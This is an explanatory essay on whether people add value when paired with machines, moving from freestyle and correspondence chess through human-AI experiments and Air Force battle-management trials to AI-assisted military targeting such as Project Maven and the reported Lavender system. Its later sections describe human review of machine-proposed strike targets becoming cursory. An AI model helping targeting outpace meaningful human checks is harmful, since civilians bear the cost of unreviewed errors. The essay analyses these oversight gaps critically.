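A player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still have a larger average error. In an invented example, one player matches Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100 and loses a fifth of a pawn on each of the others, for an average error of 0.07 pawns a move. Another matches only 55 moves but loses just a tenth of a pawn on each of the rest, for an average error of 0.045. Freestyle teams looked more like the first player.

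Regan traced the close result on error to one group of computers, the programs in a long-running series of engine matches known as CEGT. Those programs had two hours for their first 40 moves. A freestyle team had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds a move, so some of the programs' advantage may have come from having more time.

The move-matching result is good evidence that freestyle teams played very well, but it doesn't show how much the people contributed. A team that consulted several engines and played the move most of them ranked first would tend to match another engine too, even if the person only tallied the engines' choices. Unaided machines could also enter freestyle events, so the 850 performances are not all by human-machine teams. Nobody had each team play against its own computers running alone, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about "either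 alone."

Regan addressed one possible bias. In his earlier study he had used the engine Rybka to judge moves, and many freestyle teams had played with Rybka, so they might have matched it simply by following it. He therefore switched to Stockfish, and freestyle kept its large lead on move-matching. It still led after he added five more years of newer programs.

### When nobody can win

Chess engines kept improving after the PAL tournaments ended. Correspondence chess shows what players can achieve against each other when both have computers and plenty of time. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in its 32nd world championship final had 50 days for every ten moves, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post on Chess.com.

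| ICCF final | Played | Games | Draws | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | June 2020 to October 2022 | 136 | 119 | 17, of which 13 against one player |
| 33rd | November 2022 to August 2025 | 136 | 126 | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th | since December 2024 | 105, of which 54% finished by August 2026 | all so far | 0 |

The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd ICCF World Championship final with two wins and fourteen draws. Three other players finished level with him on points, and a tiebreak separated them, according to the official results reprinted in Edwards's *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023). Excluding the games of one player who lost thirteen, 116 of the remaining 120 games were draws. Edwards wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

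No game in the next final was won through play. Gian-Maria Tani, who runs the federation's title events, recorded 126 draws and ten wins in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All ten wins followed the sudden death of the former champion A.S. Dronov, and ten players shared the title. The 34th final began with fifteen players because the federation could not find seventeen who were qualified and willing. Every game in that final finished by 23 August 2026 was a draw, according to the following year's report (Tani, 2026).

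Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the draw rate in many correspondence events at around 98 percent. He was organizing a tournament to test a new scoring system that gives extra points to a player who finishes a drawn game with more material.

So many draws don't prove that the person has become useless, though they might suggest it. Chess may well be a draw when both sides play accurately, and then a small improvement in one side's play wouldn't change the result. Engines playing each other have the same problem. The Spectator noted that the leading engine championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions to avoid too many draws. Both sides in correspondence finals also have a person and a computer, so a draw between them doesn't show how an engine would do without a human partner.

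Edwards thought such an engine would struggle. His best example was a 2017 game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov. On the 12th move, Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected, even after days of calculation, because it seemed to lose a piece. When he gave them the position from a few moves later, they evaluated White as winning. Edwards had found the idea before the game, partly because he had written a book about that kind of bishop sacrifice.

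He was less confident about newer engines, which use neural networks to evaluate positions. In the research paper he wrote that the Lobanov game belonged to an earlier era and that everything had since changed. He still saw some hope in maneuvering slowly behind a fixed structure of pawns. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 2020 final and took 37 moves to make Osipov advance one pawn. Finishing the plan would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules of chess allow a draw after 50, so he changed course. The game still ended in a draw.

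In 2024, nine years after Work had cited the claim in Cowen's book, Cowen himself concluded that it no longer held for current chess. Cowen (2024), in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, recalled that the person's job was usually to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed. This was a large part of what Cramton and Stephen had done with Shredder and Fritz in 2005. For years, Cowen wrote, engines had been too strong for that to make sense. The choice between programs had lately come to matter again, but a program was now making it. His example was research by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who started from DeepMind's AlphaZero and combined up to ten decision-making systems into one that played better than AlphaZero alone.

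### From the board to the battlefield

Even so, people could add more in war than in chess. Whether they do depends on which features of chess made the engines so strong, and whether a particular military task shares them.

The clearest difference between chess and war is the rules. A chess program has a complete list of legal moves and can calculate exactly what the board will look like after each one. Nobody can write such a list for a battle. In the April 2015 speech, Work mentioned that the Pentagon had just used data from other sensors to guide a Tomahawk, a missile built to hit targets on land, at a ship. An opponent's program that knew the Tomahawk only as a land-attack missile would not have considered that move. This is a reason to keep people involved, because they can invent options and notice when the enemy has invented one. The difference matters less for narrow jobs, such as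 deciding whether to fire at an incoming rocket, where a computer has fewer options than a chess player.

Chess players see the whole board, while a commander sees a fraction of the enemy's forces. This hidden information gives a person an advantage over a machine only if, like Petrov, he knows something the machine doesn't. In his essay, Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where hidden cards make bluffing and risk management important, but he also observed that poker programs were improving against strong players. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals.

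The case for people is somewhat better on the closely related problem of deception. Chess has no decoys, but Cramton and Stephen still hid their identities so that opponents would take them seriously, and they read Dobrov's state of mind from his clock. An enemy will try much harder to deceive. Work's speech listed deception, along with cyber and electronic attack, among the methods of what Chinese strategists call "informationalized" warfare. A decoy designed to fool a sensor may not fool a person looking at other evidence, but people are easy to deceive too, and an enemy will study how to fool both.

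In the fastest fights, a person has little time to contribute. In a 60-move freestyle game each side had about 75 seconds a move, and the 2005 winners partly blamed the short time limit for their worst moments. They nearly lost a quarter-final game because they couldn't resolve one position in time. A ship's crew under missile attack has less time than that, while a staff planning tomorrow's operation has much more. But correspondence players have days for each move and still hardly ever win, so extra time doesn't guarantee that a person has anything to contribute.

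Kasparov's lesson about process applies less well to war because soldiers get less feedback than chess players. Every chess game ends with an undisputed result, and players can test an opening hundreds of times in a month, which is how Cramton and Stephen learned when to distrust each engine. Soldiers rarely get the same chance, because battles are infrequent, no two are alike, and it may never become clear whether overruling the computer was right. The machine also has less reliable data to learn from, so both it and the person perform worse, and the person loses the means to find out when the machine is wrong. Exercises and wargames can replace some of the missing experience if they resemble the real enemy.

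Finally, chess players may not attack each other's computers. Work told the Army War College that an enemy would constantly try to get into American networks and disrupt command, and he pointed out that one battalion in Afghanistan had once spread out into 77 separate units. Even in chess, losing the machine can hurt a player's results. Edwards blamed Russian players' finish near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad, a team event, on sanctions that kept them from getting powerful computers. He also ran two servers in case one failed.

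An attack on the machine gives an army a reason to keep people who can fight without it, provided they have kept up the skill. If the attack cuts the link between person and machine instead, a pilot in the aircraft can take over, but a drone operator hundreds of miles away can't help, and the drone has to carry on alone or stop.

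## Experiments on people deciding with machines

No freestyle chess tournament had teams play against their own computers running alone. Researchers have since made that comparison many times with other tasks, most of them civilian. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes.

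An effect size puts results measured in different units on one scale. The researchers divided the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If unaided people average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with software average 65, the effect size is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

On average, people with software outscored people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74 percent of unaided people. But person-software pairs scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39 below.

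That benchmark is demanding because the researchers knew from the results which partner was stronger, while a commander choosing in advance might guess wrong.

### When the pairs gained

The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than software alone, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the software was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection produced both outcomes with the same interface and pool of participants. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the software 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the software 73 percent and the pair 69 percent.

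Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the software is wrong, but they did not test that explanation directly. If it is right, it is awkward for the Third Offset strategy. Robert Work wanted learning machines for jobs they do better than people, and on such jobs, people paired with machines in the laboratory did worse than the machines alone.

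The type of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, pairs did better by 0.19, though that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile is a task of the first kind and drafting a plan of attack is closer to the second, so results for one may not apply to the other.

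In more than 95 percent of the cases, the person saw the software's answer and then made the final choice. Adding the software's confidence level or an explanation did not significantly change how the pair performed relative to the better partner working alone. Only three experiments divided the job between the partners beforehand. Their four effect sizes averaged 0.22 in the pair's favor, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could easily be negative.

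The results also varied enormously across experiments, and the researchers estimated that almost 98 percent of the variation came from something other than sampling error. Their average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular military job. It also counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues noted that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile, even with lower average accuracy, if that person prevents rare and very serious mistakes. This is close to Scharre's case for a human fail-safe.

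Most of that software predated modern chatbots. A follow-up restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Again, people assisted by software beat unaided people, by an effect size of 0.53, but trailed the better of the person or the software working alone, by 0.35. Pairs did better against both benchmarks when people and software handled different parts of a job.

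The new figures are tentative because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The shortfall of 0.35 is based on 171 effect sizes, about 9 percent of the total, because most experimenters never tested the software alone. The comparisons between ways of working together are exploratory, since experiments that divided the labor may also have differed in other ways.

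### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Those collections mix doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied a task closer to a military decision with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten more pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds per picture and some features partly or wholly hidden.

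After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds, except in a control condition, where they got no advice and their first answer stood. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the experimenters described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters also randomized whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched their answers and scored each participant's background in AI by combining general familiarity, hands-on experience and a short quiz. People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of switching after hearing from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle of the scale and dropped to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much,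 and people who know a lot trust it more sensibly. Confidence mattered as well. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time on an algorithm's advice, while those who got them all right switched 18 percent of the time.

The rise and fall is modest, and only 25 participants reached the top of the scale by answering both quiz questions correctly. Switching also isn't always an error, since someone who corrects a mistake counts the same as someone who is talked into one. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence for training than the curve.

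The experiment doesn't show how well a person and a machine could decide together, because neither did much better than chance. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five in practice, when guessing between two answers would average 2.5, and the advice was right only half the time.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture gave the answer, cadets made a mistake by following the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Those figures appear to include rounds where the algorithm was right. For only the rounds where it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent after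 adjusting for differences such as skill in practice.

The gap is large. Kahn and colleagues suggested that military education helps to explain it, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove this. The civilians answered in 2022, before many people had much experience with AI tools, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also volunteers, who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They were far better at recognizing the aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians, although the adjusted estimates account for this difference.

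Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets and civilians rejected *correct* advice at about the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials respectively. They called this algorithm aversion, meaning an unwarranted distrust of software. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower. They counted anyone who didn't switch after correct advice, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if that included people who already had the right answer. The study therefore gives decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but very little evidence about whether they reject good advice.

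### Battle managers in Las Vegas

The US Air Force tested AI tools with some of the people who would use them in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, an experiment it ran in three rounds in Las Vegas in 2025. The main participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* dates the first round to April. In the official release, reposted as MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon said that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve the quality of decisions. He was more modest about accuracy, telling Breaking Defense that machine errors were "on par with human error," which he thought was not bad for a week of coding.

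The second round, in July, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, reports that six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without software and then built tools to help them. The software responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Its accuracy again matched theirs. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent.

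Estimates of the gain in speed vary a lot. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quoted Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the program, as saying that machines had been 16 times faster. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Major General Robert Claude put the gain at about 400 times, compared with human staff who needed some 16 minutes to produce three plans. Claude added that not all of the machines' plans would work and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

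That check would be hard to do by hand. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading at that pace would have 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked its own options, so an officer would look at the top few and rely on the software to have ranked the right ones highest.

In the third round, held in the autumn, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on whole courses of action, plans that set out which forces do what and in which order. The problems ranged from airstrikes to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the official account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid.

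Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had picked problems outside the operators' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified stand-ins for the real data. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages beforehand and forgot some of the material under pressure, while the developers of the winning tool had cleaned and reformatted the same material for their software. None of the tools was ready for use, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

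The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against a typical result for people. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or for the best human crew, name the companies, or give the number of participants. It also did not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The figures of 97 and 48 are therefore not a general measure of officers against software, but the gap is wide, and stale training or bad luck seems unlikely to account for all of it.

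In May 2026 the Air Force ran a two-week event that combined tools from all three earlier rounds. Space Force personnel took part and four allied nations observed, according to *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, EIN Presswire's repost of the official release. In July, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on another round.

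### What a laboratory leaves out

Laboratory pairs may perform worse than real ones, partly because most participants first use the software on the day of the experiment. Cramton and Stephen, the freestyle chess winners, had learned their engines' habits beforehand, but people in the aircraft experiment got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not learn when the adviser was wrong. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited from online task sites gained less from AI than other participants did, which fits the idea that skill and commitment matter. The 2024 collection also excluded any job that neither partner could do alone, although some of the best uses for a team may be such jobs.

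There are equally good reasons to think laboratory experiments overstate how well human-machine teams perform. Experimenters choose problems with a known right answer so they can score the results, but many problems in war have none. Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and no enemy was feeding the software decoys or jamming its link to the operator. In DASH, staff even improvised the weather, announcing airfield closures by hand. Publication bias may also inflate the results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments were more likely to be published if software helped people, but they found no such sign when comparing teams with whichever did better alone, the person or the software.

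Real conditions would also change which partner is stronger, a factor that influenced the results more than almost anything else the researchers examined. Fear and fatigue impair people but not software. Ohlund wanted his operators under stress for realism, and the stress probably widened the machines' lead. Jamming and deception could reverse the lead. A skilled officer might then be the better partner, and the pair might outperform either one alone, as it did with the birds. But the officer would have to notice that the software had failed, and crews have missed such failures in real accidents with automatic defenses.

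### The three-arm test

Testing Work's claim requires three groups facing the same problems under the same time limit: people alone, software alone, and people using that software. Without the software-only group, a disappointing team can look like a success, as the fake-review pairs would have.

| Experiment | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
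| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Aircraft identification (Horowitz and Kahn) | First answers, before advice | Not tested; advice right or wrong at random | Final answers, after advice |
| DASH, second round | Tested | Accuracy about equal to people's | Tested, but no separate accuracy score in the official account |
| DASH, third round | 48% of plans valid | 97% for the best tool | No score in the official account |

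If law or policy requires a person to approve every attack, software alone isn't an option, and an experiment needs only two arms, crews with the tool and crews without it. Vaccaro and colleagues made the same allowance for jobs that nobody may fully automate. The evidence on whether crews do better with the tool is encouraging. It justifies buying the software for crews who would be there anyway, but it doesn't support Work's claim that the crews make the machine better.

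DASH came close to testing the stronger claim. The second round compared crews with and without software, and the third scored software and people separately. Dogfight trials have likewise matched a pilot against a program, but have not tested the two as a team. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH's third round, described some of the software's drafts as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. The Air Force would also need to score the plans after operators have worked on those drafts, using judges who don't know which plans are which. Those scores would show whether the finished plans were better than the drafts, or better than the best tool's output.

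A useful version would also run for weeks, so that crews could learn the tool's weaknesses. It would include an opposing team that tries to fool the software and cut its connections, and count disastrous plans separately from merely poor ones. It would need many problems, because with a tool as accurate as the best one in the third round, an operator would have only three bad plans to catch in every hundred.

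## Learning machines and decision aids in military use

The Pentagon began using learning machines without waiting for a three-arm test. Robert Work signed the memo that set up its main program in 2017, and in 2026 software developed from that program helped American forces choose targets in a war with Iran.

Work had expected software to give early warning of covert moves like Russia's in Ukraine and to direct analysts to the right satellite images. In March 2016, the Department of Defense quoted him as saying that a group of small commercial satellites would send down 10 terabytes of data a day, which deep-learning machines would interpret. He also wanted better displays, and in his 2015 California interview, transcribed by the U.S. Department of Defense, he praised the data company Palantir for avoiding automated solutions and presenting data in whatever form suited the decision-maker.

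Warning was the hardest of these. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* quoted the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, who said the worst intelligence failure since 2001 was the inability to predict the plans and intentions of Russia's leaders. Software can count vehicles near a border, but a count doesn't show what the government that sent them intends. Most of the public evidence on the Pentagon's software concerns finding and striking objects, and little of it concerns warning.

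In Eliason (2017), *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, Work described the person's role to the military's own journal. Machines would communicate with each other while the human "literally just watches the information flow" until he sees a need to intervene. In Work's chess example, by contrast, the person chose every move. Someone who watches has to recognize when to step in, and Bainbridge had warned that people who mostly watch get little practice. Work said the Pentagon still had to debate how to keep people in decisions about lethal force.

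### From drone video to artillery

Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who joined Work's strategy team in 2016, linked the Third Offset to the software. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), credits him with persuading Work to concentrate on artificial intelligence. Work's 2017 memo created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, and put Cukor in charge. Cukor said that people and computers would "work symbiotically" to detect objects. His wording, quoted in *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, was close to Licklider's in 1960.

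Maven began because the military had too few analysts to watch all the video its drones recorded in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of it went unseen. For comparison, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

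The team trained computer-vision models, which recognize objects in pictures, on images labeled by hand. People had labeled 150,000 images by December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

Cukor then shifted the project from its original purpose toward connecting intelligence directly to operations. He found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys quickly to crises. From 2020 the corps ran exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practiced finding and firing on targets while software companies revised their tools every 90 days. Probasco reports that the change caused friction, partly because it took money from the intelligence community's plans. The change also made software errors more serious, because a wrong picture that would waste a few minutes of an analyst's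 time can lead an artillery headquarters to launch a strike.

### How a detection becomes a strike

The exercises produced the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that brings together intelligence feeds, possible targets and available weapons. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which an early version scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. After soldiers confirmed the identification, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

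The current process has more steps. CSIS and Probasco describe it in broadly the same way:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Can consult any source on the map |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Select | Displays the target beside friendly forces and other data | Decides whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
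| Match | Ranks available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike | Picks one |
| Approve | Carries the request to whoever must approve it | Orders or refuses the strike |
| Assess | Shows images of the result and stores the assessment | Judges the damage |

In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

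The software doesn't determine how many people must agree. In the corps's version, Probasco writes, a request goes up the chain of command. CSIS describes Pentagon demonstrations in which the user who picks the weapon can also order the strike. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* reports that the person at the end can either order the strike or seek further approval. A strike that counts as a human decision might therefore pass through several officers or depend mainly on one.

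Analysts who only confirm the software's labels can reject its false alarms, but they can't find a tank it never marked. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. If these figures were the shares of real tanks each would find, and their errors were independent, then out of 100 tanks Maven would mark 60 and analysts checking only those would confirm about 50, while analysts who examined every image would find 84. Much of Maven's training data came from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

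No staff can examine every image. Analysts who examined a tenth of them unaided would find about eight tanks, and they would have to examine 60 percent to match the 50 they find with the software's help. A program less accurate than the people it assists can therefore still make them far more productive. This is a good argument for using Maven to direct attention, but a much weaker one for accepting its label as final, because the person is better at judging what an object is.

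### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence for the Maven Smart System is Probasco's report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 staff, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

The hundredfold saving would still be large after a considerable discount, but there are reasons to doubt the figure. Probasco doesn't say by what measure the two cells were equal. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Satellites and networks also improved over those twenty years, so some of the saving would probably have come without artificial intelligence. The count of 20 may also leave people out, since at least 21 companies worked on the system and their engineers sat beside the soldiers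 during exercises.

Probasco studied how the Army built the system, leaving out operational details because the system is in use. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. Many interviewees had a stake in the project's success. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged progress by targeting efficiency, a measure that rewards speed and small staffs more directly than it penalizes wrong targets.

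The interviews contain some evidence that people contributed to the team's results. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm's performance dropped when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. A team must be able to notice such failures to outperform the machine alone. Probasco doesn't say how often people caught them or how many they missed.

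Cukor has given a reason to think faster work need not be more careless. He said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If these figures are literal, an analyst who worked on a target for 100 minutes spent three of them on analysis. If software did all the gathering, he could analyze 33 targets in the same time with no less thought for each, or spend all 100 minutes on one. But gathering data may also be how an analyst notices that two reports conflict, in which case some of the 97 percent was analysis too.

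Army leaders hope to use the time to make more targeting decisions. According to Probasco, their goal is for a unit to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time for all its steps.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The system marked 37,000 potential targets, according to NDTV, which cites the Guardian. One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The magazine also reported that the army adopted the system widely after a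 sample check found it was right about 90 percent of the time.

Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the system were 90 percent accurate across the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong. Checking that the target is male would catch the women among them but not the men whom the system had mistaken for fighters.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying it used no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

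The military's account of its rules and the officers' account of the practice could both be true, because a requirement to examine each target doesn't set how long the examination lasts. But the witnesses are few and anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the logs that would show how long reviews took and how often officers rejected a target. If the officers are right, human approval gave men on the list almost no protection, and the practice would be a clear case of Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur.

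Lavender's outputs were also harder to check than the Maven detections described above. An analyst can confirm that a shape is a tank by looking at it, but membership of an armed group isn't visible in a picture. A reviewer has to go back to the underlying intelligence, and 20 seconds leaves almost no time for that.

### The Iran war and language models

American forces used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in 2026. Defense officials say it helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CSIS puts the first day's total above 1,000 and says this is ten times what was possible before the system, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it used for comparison. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long officers spent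 on each decision, because many worked at once and planners could have chosen some of the targets long before the war.

By then the system included language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to classified networks, though a dispute over contract limits has since put Claude's place there in doubt. Staff can use such models to ask questions about documents they upload or to build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the Maven program at the government's mapping agency, told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, propose courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of detections.

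An unnamed official at the agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which would make it fifty times faster overall. CSIS repeats the figures without explaining how they were measured. Batir's claim about intentions comes closest to Work's old hope of early warning. It would need to be tested against real crises, including those where the enemy did nothing.

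A language model's output is harder to check than a yellow box because the box appears on top of the evidence, while a summary may rest on thousands of pages the reader hasn't seen. Officials told Military Times that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading them at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people eight hours. In practice, an officer can open a few of the sources or judge whether the summary sounds right, but a false summary can also sound right.

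A human check also fails if the person relies on the same bad information as the machine. On 28 February 2026 a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV reports that later investigations raised questions about outdated intelligence and failures in the targeting process. This doesn't establish that software proposed the school. But if a proposed target is based on an outdated file, an officer who checks it against the same file will find that the two agree, however careful he is.

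Officials have been more specific about how fast these systems work than about how people check their output. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff could now identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out "all from one system," where they had once moved information by hand among eight or nine. MeriTalk (2024) quoted General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps describing software that finds potential targets and a digital link that passes them to a shooter. CSIS says analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." It reports no test of that conclusion, and part of its account relies on unpublished Palantir documents. None of these descriptions includes a minimum review time or the share of proposals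 that people reject.

Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting software may move faster than people can authenticate its targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further, arguing that Western armies can't keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed. It calls on allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now on which judgments should stay with people.

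The Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make Maven a permanent program. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, after about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

### What the strike record can show

Wartime use can't show whether Maven improved American targeting, because nobody fought the same war without it. The Pentagon also decides which results to publish. Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, that the number of strikes the software aided in Iraq and Syria after its arrival in December 2017 remains classified.

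Shabibi tried to get around this using Somalia, where Maven also arrived in December 2017 and where Airwars keeps its own count of strikes and deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the result. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the remaining 19 or so deaths reflect a higher rate.

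Even those 19 can't be blamed on the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for part of Somalia, where strikes had previously required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes the software's role almost impossible to establish. The figures count against any claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian deaths there. Maven could have made things worse, or it could have prevented deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

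During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A tally of correct detections would count Maven's detection as a success, but whether the attack was a mistake depends on who was in the vehicle, which was for the commander to judge.

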